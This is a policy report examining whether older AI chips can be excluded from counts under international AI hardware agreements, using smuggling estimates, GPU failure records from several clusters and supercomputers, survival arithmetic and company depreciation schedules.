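# Do older AI chips stop mattering? Failure, obsolescence and the accounting of existing stocks

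## The argument that old AI chips need not be counted

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI. Most of these proposals work by controlling hardware, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find, count and switch off chips far more easily than they can police software. Enforcing such an agreement requires knowing where the chips are. This looks manageable for chips that have yet to leave the factory, but it is much harder for the millions that companies already own, some of which were smuggled.

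Waiting might solve the problem of counting old AI chips. Old chips break, lose their value, use a lot of electricity for the work they do and end up as a small part of a fast-growing total, so an agreement could perhaps count recent chips and ignore the rest. Whether this would work depends on how chips age and on what it means for a chip to "matter".

### AI chips and how to measure them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that AI requires. Examples include Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

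New generations of chips displace old ones quickly. In Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales, Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022 and only 15,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Combined sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 rose from 6,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 791,000 two years later, then fell to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025. By then Nvidia was selling nearly 890,000 chips a quarter from the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping the generation after that, Rubin. Buyers switch because they get more for their money. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. "Older chips" here means accelerators at least one generation behind those now selling in volume. By the end of 2026 that includes the H100, the industry's standard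 chip two years earlier.

A FLOP, the basic unit of computing work, is a single arithmetic operation, like one multiplication. Total FLOP measure the size of a job, such as a training run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI.

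Because chips differ so much in speed, a plain count of them can mislead. Analysts therefore often convert to H100-equivalents. The method, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is to divide a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. On this scale an A100 counts as about 0.32 and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5. The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, counts as only 0.15. Because the conversion uses rated speed alone, it leaves out memory, the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip, and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where raw arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

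### New chips and existing chips

Anyone who wants to control the world's AI chips has to deal with both the flow of chips that factories will produce after an agreement starts and the stock they have already produced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat these as separate problems with different prospects.

The supply of new AI chips depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and if that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this would be enough today.

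The existing stock has no such bottleneck. Most of it would come under monitoring through declarations that parties make when they join, but they may leave some chips out. If the undeclared chips together exceed the agreement's compute threshold (the quantity of computing power above which it forbids or monitors an activity), their owner can break the agreement without acquiring new chips, even if control of the factories is perfect.

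Searching for the missing chips works well only when many of them are in one place. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The sample had only four of these smaller sites, and nobody had tried to hide them. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but an owner who spreads chips over many small sites still has a good chance of escaping this kind of search.

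If control of the factories holds, the hidden stock of chips cannot grow after the agreement begins. Its owners can keep the chips they have but cannot replace them as they age, so ageing looks like a possible solution to the problem of hidden chips.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten take their numbers from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Epoch attributes 15.7 million of the world total of 20.2 million to specific companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies and some unknown.

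The paper calls these "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 was also roughly 20 million, which makes the two units easy to confuse, so the Chinese figure is a better test. In Epoch AI's sales table, the Nvidia chips designed for China and Huawei's Ascend chips add up to about 3 million physical chips but only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the paper's figure for China matches the second number.

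Inspectors have to find physical chips, and an older stock contains more of them for the same computing power. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B200s or more than three million A100s.

"Traced" here means that Epoch AI has worked out who probably owns the 15.7 million H100-equivalents, not where they are. It starts from chip makers' revenue and divides it among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts estimate how that half splits among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the rest. *AI Chip Owners* leaves location out of its scope. A separate Epoch AI project does identify individual data centres, but the sites it had found when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote held 15% of the world total.

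Epoch AI lists four main kinds of owner for the 3.36 million under "other": smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, projects that foreign governments back, businesses that buy their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. Some of these publish enough to reconstruct their holdings. Epoch AI used the chip counts and power capacity in the financial filings of CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist cloud companies, to estimate that it had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work of this sort would shrink the part with no identifiable owner to something on the order of a million. This part is the untraced stock, meaning existing chips whose owner or location the parties to an agreement cannot establish. The estimate is a rough judgement, and the "other" figure it starts from is also uncertain, because that figure is a remainder and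 any mistake about a big company changes it. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated "other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

All these ownership figures are for the end of 2025, and the world total has risen a good deal since. *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford HAI, gives a lower total, 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the same growth rate that Epoch AI published in January 2026, when its data for the last quarter of 2025 were still incomplete. A newer Epoch AI dataset uses customs records to track where chips went, whereas the ownership data track who bought them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the newer dataset shows that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. In the ownership data, Chinese companies had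 just over 5% through official channels. Smuggling would explain part of the difference.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has developed in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

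A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so in principle one can count it at either end. For its estimate, Epoch AI built a model of each end, with a range of plausible values for every uncertain input, and ran both models many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

For the supply-side estimate, Epoch AI collected the cases in indictments and press investigations. These total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case is proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China,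 so the model lowers the total to account for both uncertainties. It then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling. The central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggled volume has come to light, a rate Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For its demand-side estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024. The model uses a range of 20 to 200 vendors for 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000 chips. The published figure is a weighted average of this and the supply-side estimate, which gets more weight because its cases come with specific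 quantities.

The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators have seen. The known cases could be most of the trade, if that share is 80%, or a small sample of it, if the share is 10%. Epoch AI accepts that there is not enough evidence to tell which, and also points out that averaging the two models narrows the interval and raises the median. Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 volume at about 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of vendors.

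The directly documented trade is far smaller than any of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found records of 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes over about six months, and of 50 export shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It judges that these counts almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named explicitly in a document.

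The 3.36 million already includes the smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that they did not come from the largest buyers' holdings, and its figure for Chinese customers covers only official channels, so they must be counted under "other", where they make up about a fifth of the total. On Epoch AI's figures, nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were A100s or members of the H100's generation. Older chips, by the definition above, therefore make up roughly two-thirds of the smuggled chips and a little under half of their computing power. A rule that exempted older chips would exempt a good part of the stock that is hardest to find.

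### Four premises and a conclusion

The case for leaving old chips out of the count runs as follows.

1. **Chips fail.** A chip in a data centre runs hot for years, and each year some share of the stock stops working for good. An owner who cannot buy replacements is left with a fraction (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original stock after *t* years, where *r* is the annual failure rate. If one chip in ten died each year, 59% would remain after five years.
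2. **Chips lose economic value.** Each generation does more computation per dollar, which drags down what anyone will pay to use the previous one. Eventually an old chip earns less than it costs to house and maintain, and its owner retires it.
3. **Old chips waste energy.** They need more electricity than new chips for the same computation. Where power is scarce, an old chip also occupies a connection that could feed a better one.
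4. **Old chips are outnumbered.** Production keeps growing, so any fixed stock becomes a smaller part of the total, an effect known as dilution.

On this argument, an agreement needs to count only recent chips. Its coverage rule, which defines the chips that parties must declare and track, could then exclude chips older than a set age.

Failure destroys chips, while low value and high power bills lead owners to switch them off. Dilution leaves the old chips unchanged but makes them a smaller share of a growing stock. The argument can succeed without all four premises, since a high enough failure rate, for example, would be enough on its own.

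A negotiator would have reason to want old chips left out of the count, because they have the worst records. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, and a chip that has changed hands twice is harder to trace than one still under warranty. A cut-off by age would exclude most of these poorly documented chips.

Epoch AI cites the fourth premise as one reason for not extending its data on AI hardware further back. Because production is growing so fast, it says, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's computing power even if no chip ever failed. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, because it says they hardly change the total. These simplifications are reasonable for estimating how much computing power the world has, but an inspector has a different question to answer.

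### Relative and absolute relevance

A stock of chips has relative relevance if it makes up a noticeable share of the world's computing power. It has absolute relevance if it is large enough to carry out a forbidden activity, regardless of how many chips others own.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, one of the limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and somebody has hidden 10,000 H100s. Chips run below their rated speed during training, so assume these reach 40% of it. The hidden stock then performs about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches the limit in 15 days. The table shows what happens when the world's total grows tenfold, and then if half of the hidden chips also fail.

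| World total (H100-equivalents) | Hidden H100s still working | Share of world total | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | 15 |
| 200 million | 10,000 | 0.005% | 15 |
| 200 million | 5,000 | 0.0025% | 29 |

In the second row, the hidden stock's already tiny share has fallen by nine-tenths, but the stock can still complete the banned run in a fortnight. Growth in production changes only the share. The run takes longer if chips fail or their owner stops running them, and it can take less time if someone finds a way to reach the same capability with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such algorithmic progress to continue, so an agreement would have to lower its threshold over time.

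## Failure records from AI clusters and supercomputers

If the owner of a hidden stock cannot buy more chips, the stock shrinks as its chips permanently fail. Published annual failure rates range from under half a percent to well over 30%, mostly because people counted different things. Some counted interruptions, meaning every fault that halted a computing job, while others counted only the chips that staff had to replace. Estimating how fast a hidden stock shrinks requires counts of replaced chips, which few operators publish.

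Nearly all the records concern GPUs (graphics processing units), the family of processors that includes Nvidia's AI chips.

### Where "9% a year" comes from

The best-known figure goes back to Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, has a breakdown of everything that stopped the job during 54 days of training. There were 466 interruptions. Meta had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades. Of the 419 that it had not planned, it put 148 down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Software bugs caused another 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35.3% of 419. The counts add up to 419 and the percentages only to 95, so the count is probably right.)

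The step from here to an annual rate is short:

- (148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

This sum appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, and the market-research firm TrendForce passed it on, along with the conclusion that about 27% of GPUs would fail in three years. (That is three times nine. With compounding it is 25%.)

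The arithmetic is correct, but it counts each interruption as a dead chip. One GPU can halt a job several times, and it may work again after a reset. Meta did not publish how many of the 16,384 GPUs it replaced. It did report that only three interruptions required significant manual intervention and that software handled the rest. This is weaker evidence of healthy chips than it seems, because the software can also remove a server with a dead GPU from the job and leave it for a technician.

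A single fault can stop thousands of chips because training keeps them synchronized. Each GPU processes its share of the data, all of them exchange results, and none starts the next step until all have finished the last. When one GPU fails, the whole job halts and restarts from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. For any given failure rate per chip, a job that uses more chips halts more often.

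Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives the H100 a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours, which means a failure every three hours in a cluster the size of Meta's and every three minutes in a cluster of a million. Meta's cluster ran for 21.2 million GPU-hours in those 54 days, and dividing that by the 419 unplanned interruptions in its log gives 50,700. Epoch's figure therefore seems to count every interruption, including those caused by software bugs and network cables. That means 50,000 hours, a little under six years, is probably not the lifespan of a chip. As a death rate, it would come to 17.5% a year, about twice the 9% that was already too high.

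A later record from Meta shows how much interruption rates depend on how the cluster is run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the top cause, had dropped to 7.4% of the total. The engineers attribute this drop to fixing particular faults and quickly removing misbehaving GPUs from the job. Memory had become the top cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions.

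Repeating the 9% calculation with these numbers gives roughly 3% a year. The chips themselves probably had not become three times as durable. Counting interruptions also counts some servers more than once. In this log, 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations came from seven servers.

### Faults that leave the chip usable

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during training, classifies failures by whether the GPUs remain usable. In a "hardware-operable failure", part of the job crashes or hangs, but training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. A "fatal failure" requires at least one of these. Recent GPUs can confine a memory error to the program that encountered it, so that program crashes but the GPU can run another.

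The share of failures that a restart resolves varies widely. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%. The other 77% at ByteDance are not all dead chips, because a GPU that only needs a reset is also classed as a fatal failure.

Some published failure rates cannot be rates of permanent failure. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports cutting the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs used to train a language model. If every failure were permanent, a rate of 2% a day would leave fewer than one machine in a thousand after a year, and even the improved rate adds up to 36% a year. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), a talk by Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith, points out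 that at 10,000 GPUs a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. This example shows the effect of scale, and it would be a mistake to derive a chip's lifetime from it.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, cites IBM's experience with two of its own AI clusters, where 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Compounded over a year, that is 22% to 46%. These figures include machines that were repaired and returned to service, so permanent losses would be lower. But someone hiding chips might not be able to call the vendor, so more of the failures in a hidden stock could be permanent.

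Interruptions are a serious problem for very large jobs. Salpekar and colleagues, who are engineers at Meta, expect one every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Restarting takes up to ten of those minutes, so the cluster would spend only 44% of its time training. They raise this to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups that can drop out and rejoin while the others keep training. In both cases, the owner loses at most a small fraction of the hardware.

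Failures disrupt a smaller stock less. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a training run on 10,000 H100s would stop about every five hours. Ten-minute restarts would lose 3% of the running time, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open language model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use, and whenever a server failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted.

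### Delta: errors and replacements in the same machine

The most useful record for modern AI chips, which has both kinds of count, comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States use for science and AI. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its logs.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days of observation | 895 | 146 |
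| GPU-hours | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Memory errors that the chip could not correct | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per year, as a share of GPUs | 0.36% | 0.82% |

Staff replaced four A100s over 1,098 GPU-years of operation and two H100s over 243, which gives the annual replacement rates in the last row, 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The A100s had about 3,700 critical errors for every chip replaced.

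Delta's rates rest on only six replacements, so the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Conditions were also mild. Water cooling kept the chips at around 40°C on average, and the A100s were busy only 51% of the time and the H100s 41%, less than in a commercial training cluster. Delta's H100s are also a version that Nvidia joins directly to one of its own CPUs, which may affect their reliability. Still, harder use would have to make chips fail ten or twenty times as fast to raise Delta's rates to 9% a year.

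The H100's main weakness is its memory. An H100 on Delta went about 89,000 hours between uncorrectable memory errors and an A100 about 283,000, partly because the H100 has more memory (96 gigabytes against 40). Both models have 512 spare rows of memory that the GPU can use to replace bad ones. Row replacement failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. Staff replaced two H100s, both with this kind of memory trouble, and four A100s that had stopped booting.

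Delta also had far more faults early on. Before the machine opened to users, its staff logged a critical error every 0.15 hours on average, compared with one every 1.4 hours afterwards. The six replacements in the table exclude hardware replaced during the pre-opening tests. Engineers call the usual pattern a bathtub curve, in which failures are frequent at first as manufacturing defects appear, then settle at a low and fairly steady level, and rise again when parts wear out. *AIReSim* (2026) describes a simulator of cluster reliability based on the same pattern, and adds that recent hardware has become too complex and variable to test thoroughly in the early phase.

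Most of the existing stock is past the early-failure phase, so its weakest chips have already failed. The remaining chips are sturdier and in the flattest part of the failure-rate curve, which makes hidden chips less likely to fail quickly. It is not yet known when wear-out begins. Cui and colleagues (the Delta team) saw no trend in the error rate over time, but they observed the A100s for only two and a half years. The H100 record covers less than five months, and no operator seems to have published replacement counts for Blackwell chips.

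### Summit: four-year-old GPUs

Longer records come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, whose supercomputers Titan and Summit were each the world's fastest for a time. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers double-bit errors in Summit's 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, from January 2020 to May 2022. In a double-bit error, two bits flip in the same piece of memory. The memory can detect the error but cannot correct it, so the job crashes.

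There were 295 of these memory errors in nearly two and a half years, and they occurred on only 112 GPUs. A single GPU accounted for about a tenth of the total. Among the 33 GPUs with more than one error, the median time between consecutive errors was 20 hours. Oak Ridge eventually took 11 of the 33 out of service. Counting each error as a dead chip would have given about 27 times that number. The 11 aren't a full count of failed GPUs, though, since GPUs can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

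The monthly number of double-bit errors on Summit stayed level to the end of the study, when the GPUs were around four years old, so there was no sign that the memory was wearing out. Oles and colleagues found that GPUs with heavier lifetime use were more prone to errors, which they compare to the mileage on a car. High temperature made no clear difference. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), a study of A100s on three supercomputers including Delta, found no strong link between errors and temperature, power draw or use, so the effect of heavier use is not well established.

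### Titan and its faulty resistor

Titan offers the strongest support for the view that chips fail on their own. It ran from late 2012 to August 2019 on 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. According to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, its operators had planned for one failure a day but saw only one a week for the first two and a half years. That is about 0.3% of the GPUs per year, close to the rate on Delta.

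The failures began to climb in July 2015. Double-bit errors killed 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016 alone. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each consisting of one GPU with its CPU and memory. At that rate, it would have lost 23% of its nodes in a year.

The cause, which was not found until late 2016, was on the circuit board, not in the GPU chip. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the boards had a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit permanently. The resistor was too hard to repair, so Oak Ridge had to replace the whole card, but Nvidia had stopped making the K20X. With some effort, the laboratory obtained replacements, some from existing supplies and some newly made, and had installed 9,500 by July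 2017. To choose which cards to replace, it used an Nvidia model that predicted failures from a card's age, position and exposure to heat. At the peak, the model was right more than nine times in ten.

There were not enough new cards to replace the remaining 9,188 old ones. Zimmer and colleagues (Titan's operators) put losses among the old cards at five nodes a day, or 20% a year, and among the new cards at one a day, or just under 4% a year. Some of these losses may have been temporary errors on healthy cards.

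*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the lifetimes of the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in Titan before 2016. Double-bit memory errors accounted for 3,093 failures, and another 1,127 GPUs failed by losing contact with the rest of the computer. The other 15,099, or 78%, had not failed when Oak Ridge retired them. Failures cluster at an age of about 3.5 years, and memory errors peak again later for unknown reasons.

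The 78% figure overstates six-year survival because it includes thousands of cards that Oak Ridge removed as a precaution, some of which would have failed had they stayed. The cards failed at a rate of roughly 4% or 5% per year of operation.

Heat strongly affected GPU reliability on Titan. Cold air entered the cabinets at the bottom and warmed as it rose, and Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, found that reliability depended closely on the details of the cooling. *SSH-Net* (2026), which reanalyzes the same data with a neural network, shows the same difference in reliability between the top and bottom of a cabinet. Temperature hardly mattered on Summit, which was water-cooled, so heat probably becomes the main threat only when a GPU runs fairly hot.

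Titan shows that a stock of chips can run reliably for years and then start losing a fifth of them a year because of one cheap component. The same could happen to a hidden stock that consists mostly of one model. But an agreement can't rely on a defect that may not exist, and nobody predicted Titan's. Even with the defect, Titan was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world when it closed.

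### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

An article in Tom's Hardware popularized the claim that data-centre GPUs at cloud companies are busy 60% to 70% of the time and, at that load, wear out in one or two years, three at most. If this were true, old chips would hardly need counting.

The estimate for AI GPUs, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", comes from an unnamed principal architect for generative AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company. An anonymous investor posted the quotation on social media, and Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's name. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the post and concluded that it probably shows part of an interview by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Such insiders have a reason to sound surer than they are, though the architect hedged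 with "I think". No supporting data have been made public.

Delta's A100s had been in service for about two and a half years when the study ended, and 444 of the original 448 were still in place. Their load was lighter than 60% to 70%, but not by enough to explain the difference. From Titan's published curves, Goedecke reads a three-year survival rate of over 95% for GPUs in the bottom third of each cabinet, which was the best cooled. Their six-year rate was between about 60% and 90%, depending on exact position. As far as anyone can tell, Summit kept most of its V100s throughout its life, and cloud companies still rent out A100s that are well past three years old. Tom's Hardware supported the architect's estimate with a 9% annual failure rate taken from Meta's log, but at that rate about three-quarters of the chips would still be working after three years, when the architect expected none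 to be left.

Goedecke concedes that newer GPUs draw more power and that AI work may be harder on them than Titan's workloads were. Both are possible, but neither would be enough to cut a life of well over six years to two. Three years is more defensible as a guess about how long a GPU is profitable to keep, but that is a different question from how long the hardware lasts.

### How many chips survive

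The table puts the rates above into the survival formula, (1 − *r*)^*t*. It also gives each stock's half-life, the time until half the chips are gone, which is ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years.

| Annual failure rate | Where it comes from | Left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100s replaced on Delta | 99% | 98% | 96% | 192 years |
| 1% | A round figure for a well-run cluster | 97% | 94% | 90% | 69 years |
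| 5% | Titan's original cards, roughly | 86% | 74% | 60% | 14 years |
| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, read as deaths | 75% | 57% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | Titan's old cards after 2017 | 51% | 26% | 11% | 3 years |

No GPU will run for 192 years. The formula only works while the failure rate stays constant, and on a bathtub curve the rate changes with age. Suppose that a stock loses 1% a year for three and a half years and then, like Titan, develops a fault and loses 20% a year. After six years 55% of it is left, almost the same as if it had lost 9% every year. A low rate today therefore doesn't guarantee low losses by the end of the decade.

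For an inspector, what counts is how much the survivors can do. The 10,000 hidden H100s from the earlier example could reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days when new to the agreement. After six years without replacements they would need:

- 16 days, if 1% fail each year
- 26 days at 9%
- 56 days at 20%

Even at Titan's worst sustained failure rate, the owner could still complete the banned run in less than two months. The run would take a year only once failures had cut the stock to about 400 chips. That would take 34 years at an annual failure rate of 9% and 14 years at 20%, and newer methods would probably have reduced the computation needed long before then.

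Chip failures help an agreement more when a hidden stock starts out barely large enough for its owner's needs. An owner who needs 5,000 working chips and has 5,500 will fall below 5,000 in the second year at a 9% annual failure rate, and in the tenth year at 1%. Outside such marginal cases, the failure rates in these records are too low for an old stock to be ignored within the first several years.

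### Spares, repair and light use

All of these records come from operators with trained staff, proper cooling and a vendor on call. The owner of a hidden stock might have none of that. No public record covers chips run without spares, kept lightly loaded for years or put into storage, so what follows is based on general principles and a few hints in the data.

Lack of repair is the strongest reason to expect faster decline. If IBM's 2% to 5% a month were all failures that the owner could never fix, between 2% and 23% of the machines would still be running after six years, and the argument's first premise would be much stronger. Even ordinary customers can wait a long time for service. In *SIGMA* (2025), which covers about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators, repair time depended mainly on the outside servicing schedule.

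Owners could fix some failures, so assuming they could never fix any is too pessimistic. Much of what breaks in a cluster is not the AI chip. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, the GPUs and their memory account for about a third of the interruptions, and many of the others involve disks, cables or software, which anyone can replace. The owner can also use parts from one broken server to repair another. A GPU is harder to repair because its memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a repair shop cannot simply swap the memory out.

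The spare parts an owner most needs are therefore working GPUs, and these can come from the owner's existing stock. To have 5,000 H100s running after six years, an owner needs to start with about 8,800 if 9% fail each year, or about 5,300 if 1% do. Buying replacements later gets harder as a model goes out of production. Oak Ridge could not get enough replacement K20X GPUs even with Nvidia's help. Someone with hidden chips would have to rely on the second-hand market, and an agreement that tracks sales of old chips as well as new ones would cut off that supply too.

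Results from Summit suggest that using the chips less might make them last longer, but idling wouldn't prevent every failure. Almost half of the separate double-bit errors during jobs on Summit happened on GPUs that the job wasn't using. Wang and colleagues note that Titan's resistors failed whether or not the card was doing any work, because current flowing through them was enough to cause failure.

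Switching the chips off altogether should avoid most of this wear, although corrosion can continue without power. Repeated heating and cooling can also loosen contacts, which Cui and colleagues mention as a common reason for a GPU to lose its connection to the rest of the computer. An owner who stored chips for years and then ran them for a month would put them through very few of these cycles. This case may be the most worrying for inspectors, because the chips would age slowly and draw no power while in storage.

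Poor cooling, by contrast, makes chips fail sooner. A concealed site has reasons to limit visible cooling equipment, so its chips could have the same problem as those at the top of Titan's cabinets. The owner can run them more slowly to reduce the heat, but training would then take longer.

Whether a chip counts as dead also depends partly on who is using it. Operators of large clusters remove a GPU after a few errors because it holds up thousands of others, while someone with fewer chips and more patience can keep it for small jobs. Oak Ridge openly took this approach with Titan from July 2017, steering the biggest jobs towards the new cards and leaving the less reliable ones to jobs that were small, short or did not need a GPU. In simulations, this gave the large jobs 33% more hours on reliable GPUs without adding any cards.

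## Depreciation schedules in company accounts

Companies typically spread the cost of an AI chip over four to six years in their accounts, a period called the depreciation schedule. Judging by failure records, most chips still work after six years, but people often quote the schedule as if it were the chip's lifespan. It is also the figure most often cited as evidence that chips lose their economic value. Since late 2025, investors have argued over whether the schedules are honest.

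### Writing off a $30,000 chip

A company that buys a chip estimates the chip's useful life and spreads the cost over that period, rather than reporting it all as an expense in the first year. Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. To calculate that amount, the company subtracts the residual value (what it expects to get for the chip at the end of its useful life) from the price, then divides the result by the useful life in years. The part of the price not yet charged is the book value.

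For a $30,000 chip with no residual value, the two schedules look like this:

| Year | Charge, 3-year life | Book value at year end | Charge, 6-year life | Book value at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
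| 6 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

Suppose the chip brings in $12,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. On the three-year schedule, its owner reports a profit of $2,000 a year for three years and then $12,000 a year for another three. On the six-year schedule, the profit is $7,000 every year. Both add up to $42,000, so the longer schedule only moves some of the profit to earlier years.

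The choice of schedule matters most for a growing company. A company that bought one $30,000 chip every year would eventually record $30,000 a year in depreciation on either schedule, as $10,000 on each of three chips or $5,000 on each of six. But if a company keeps doubling its purchases, most of its chips are always new, and the longer schedule keeps its reported profits higher for as long as that growth continues.

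Companies that revise these estimates do not restate past years. If the owner on the six-year schedule decides after two years that the chip will last only five years in total, it spreads the remaining $20,000 over the next three years, at $6,667 a year. If it instead scraps the chip after two years, it has to charge the whole $20,000 at once.

### The useful lives that companies report

The table gives the useful lives of servers in the companies' annual reports for 2025, except that Microsoft's report runs to June 2026.

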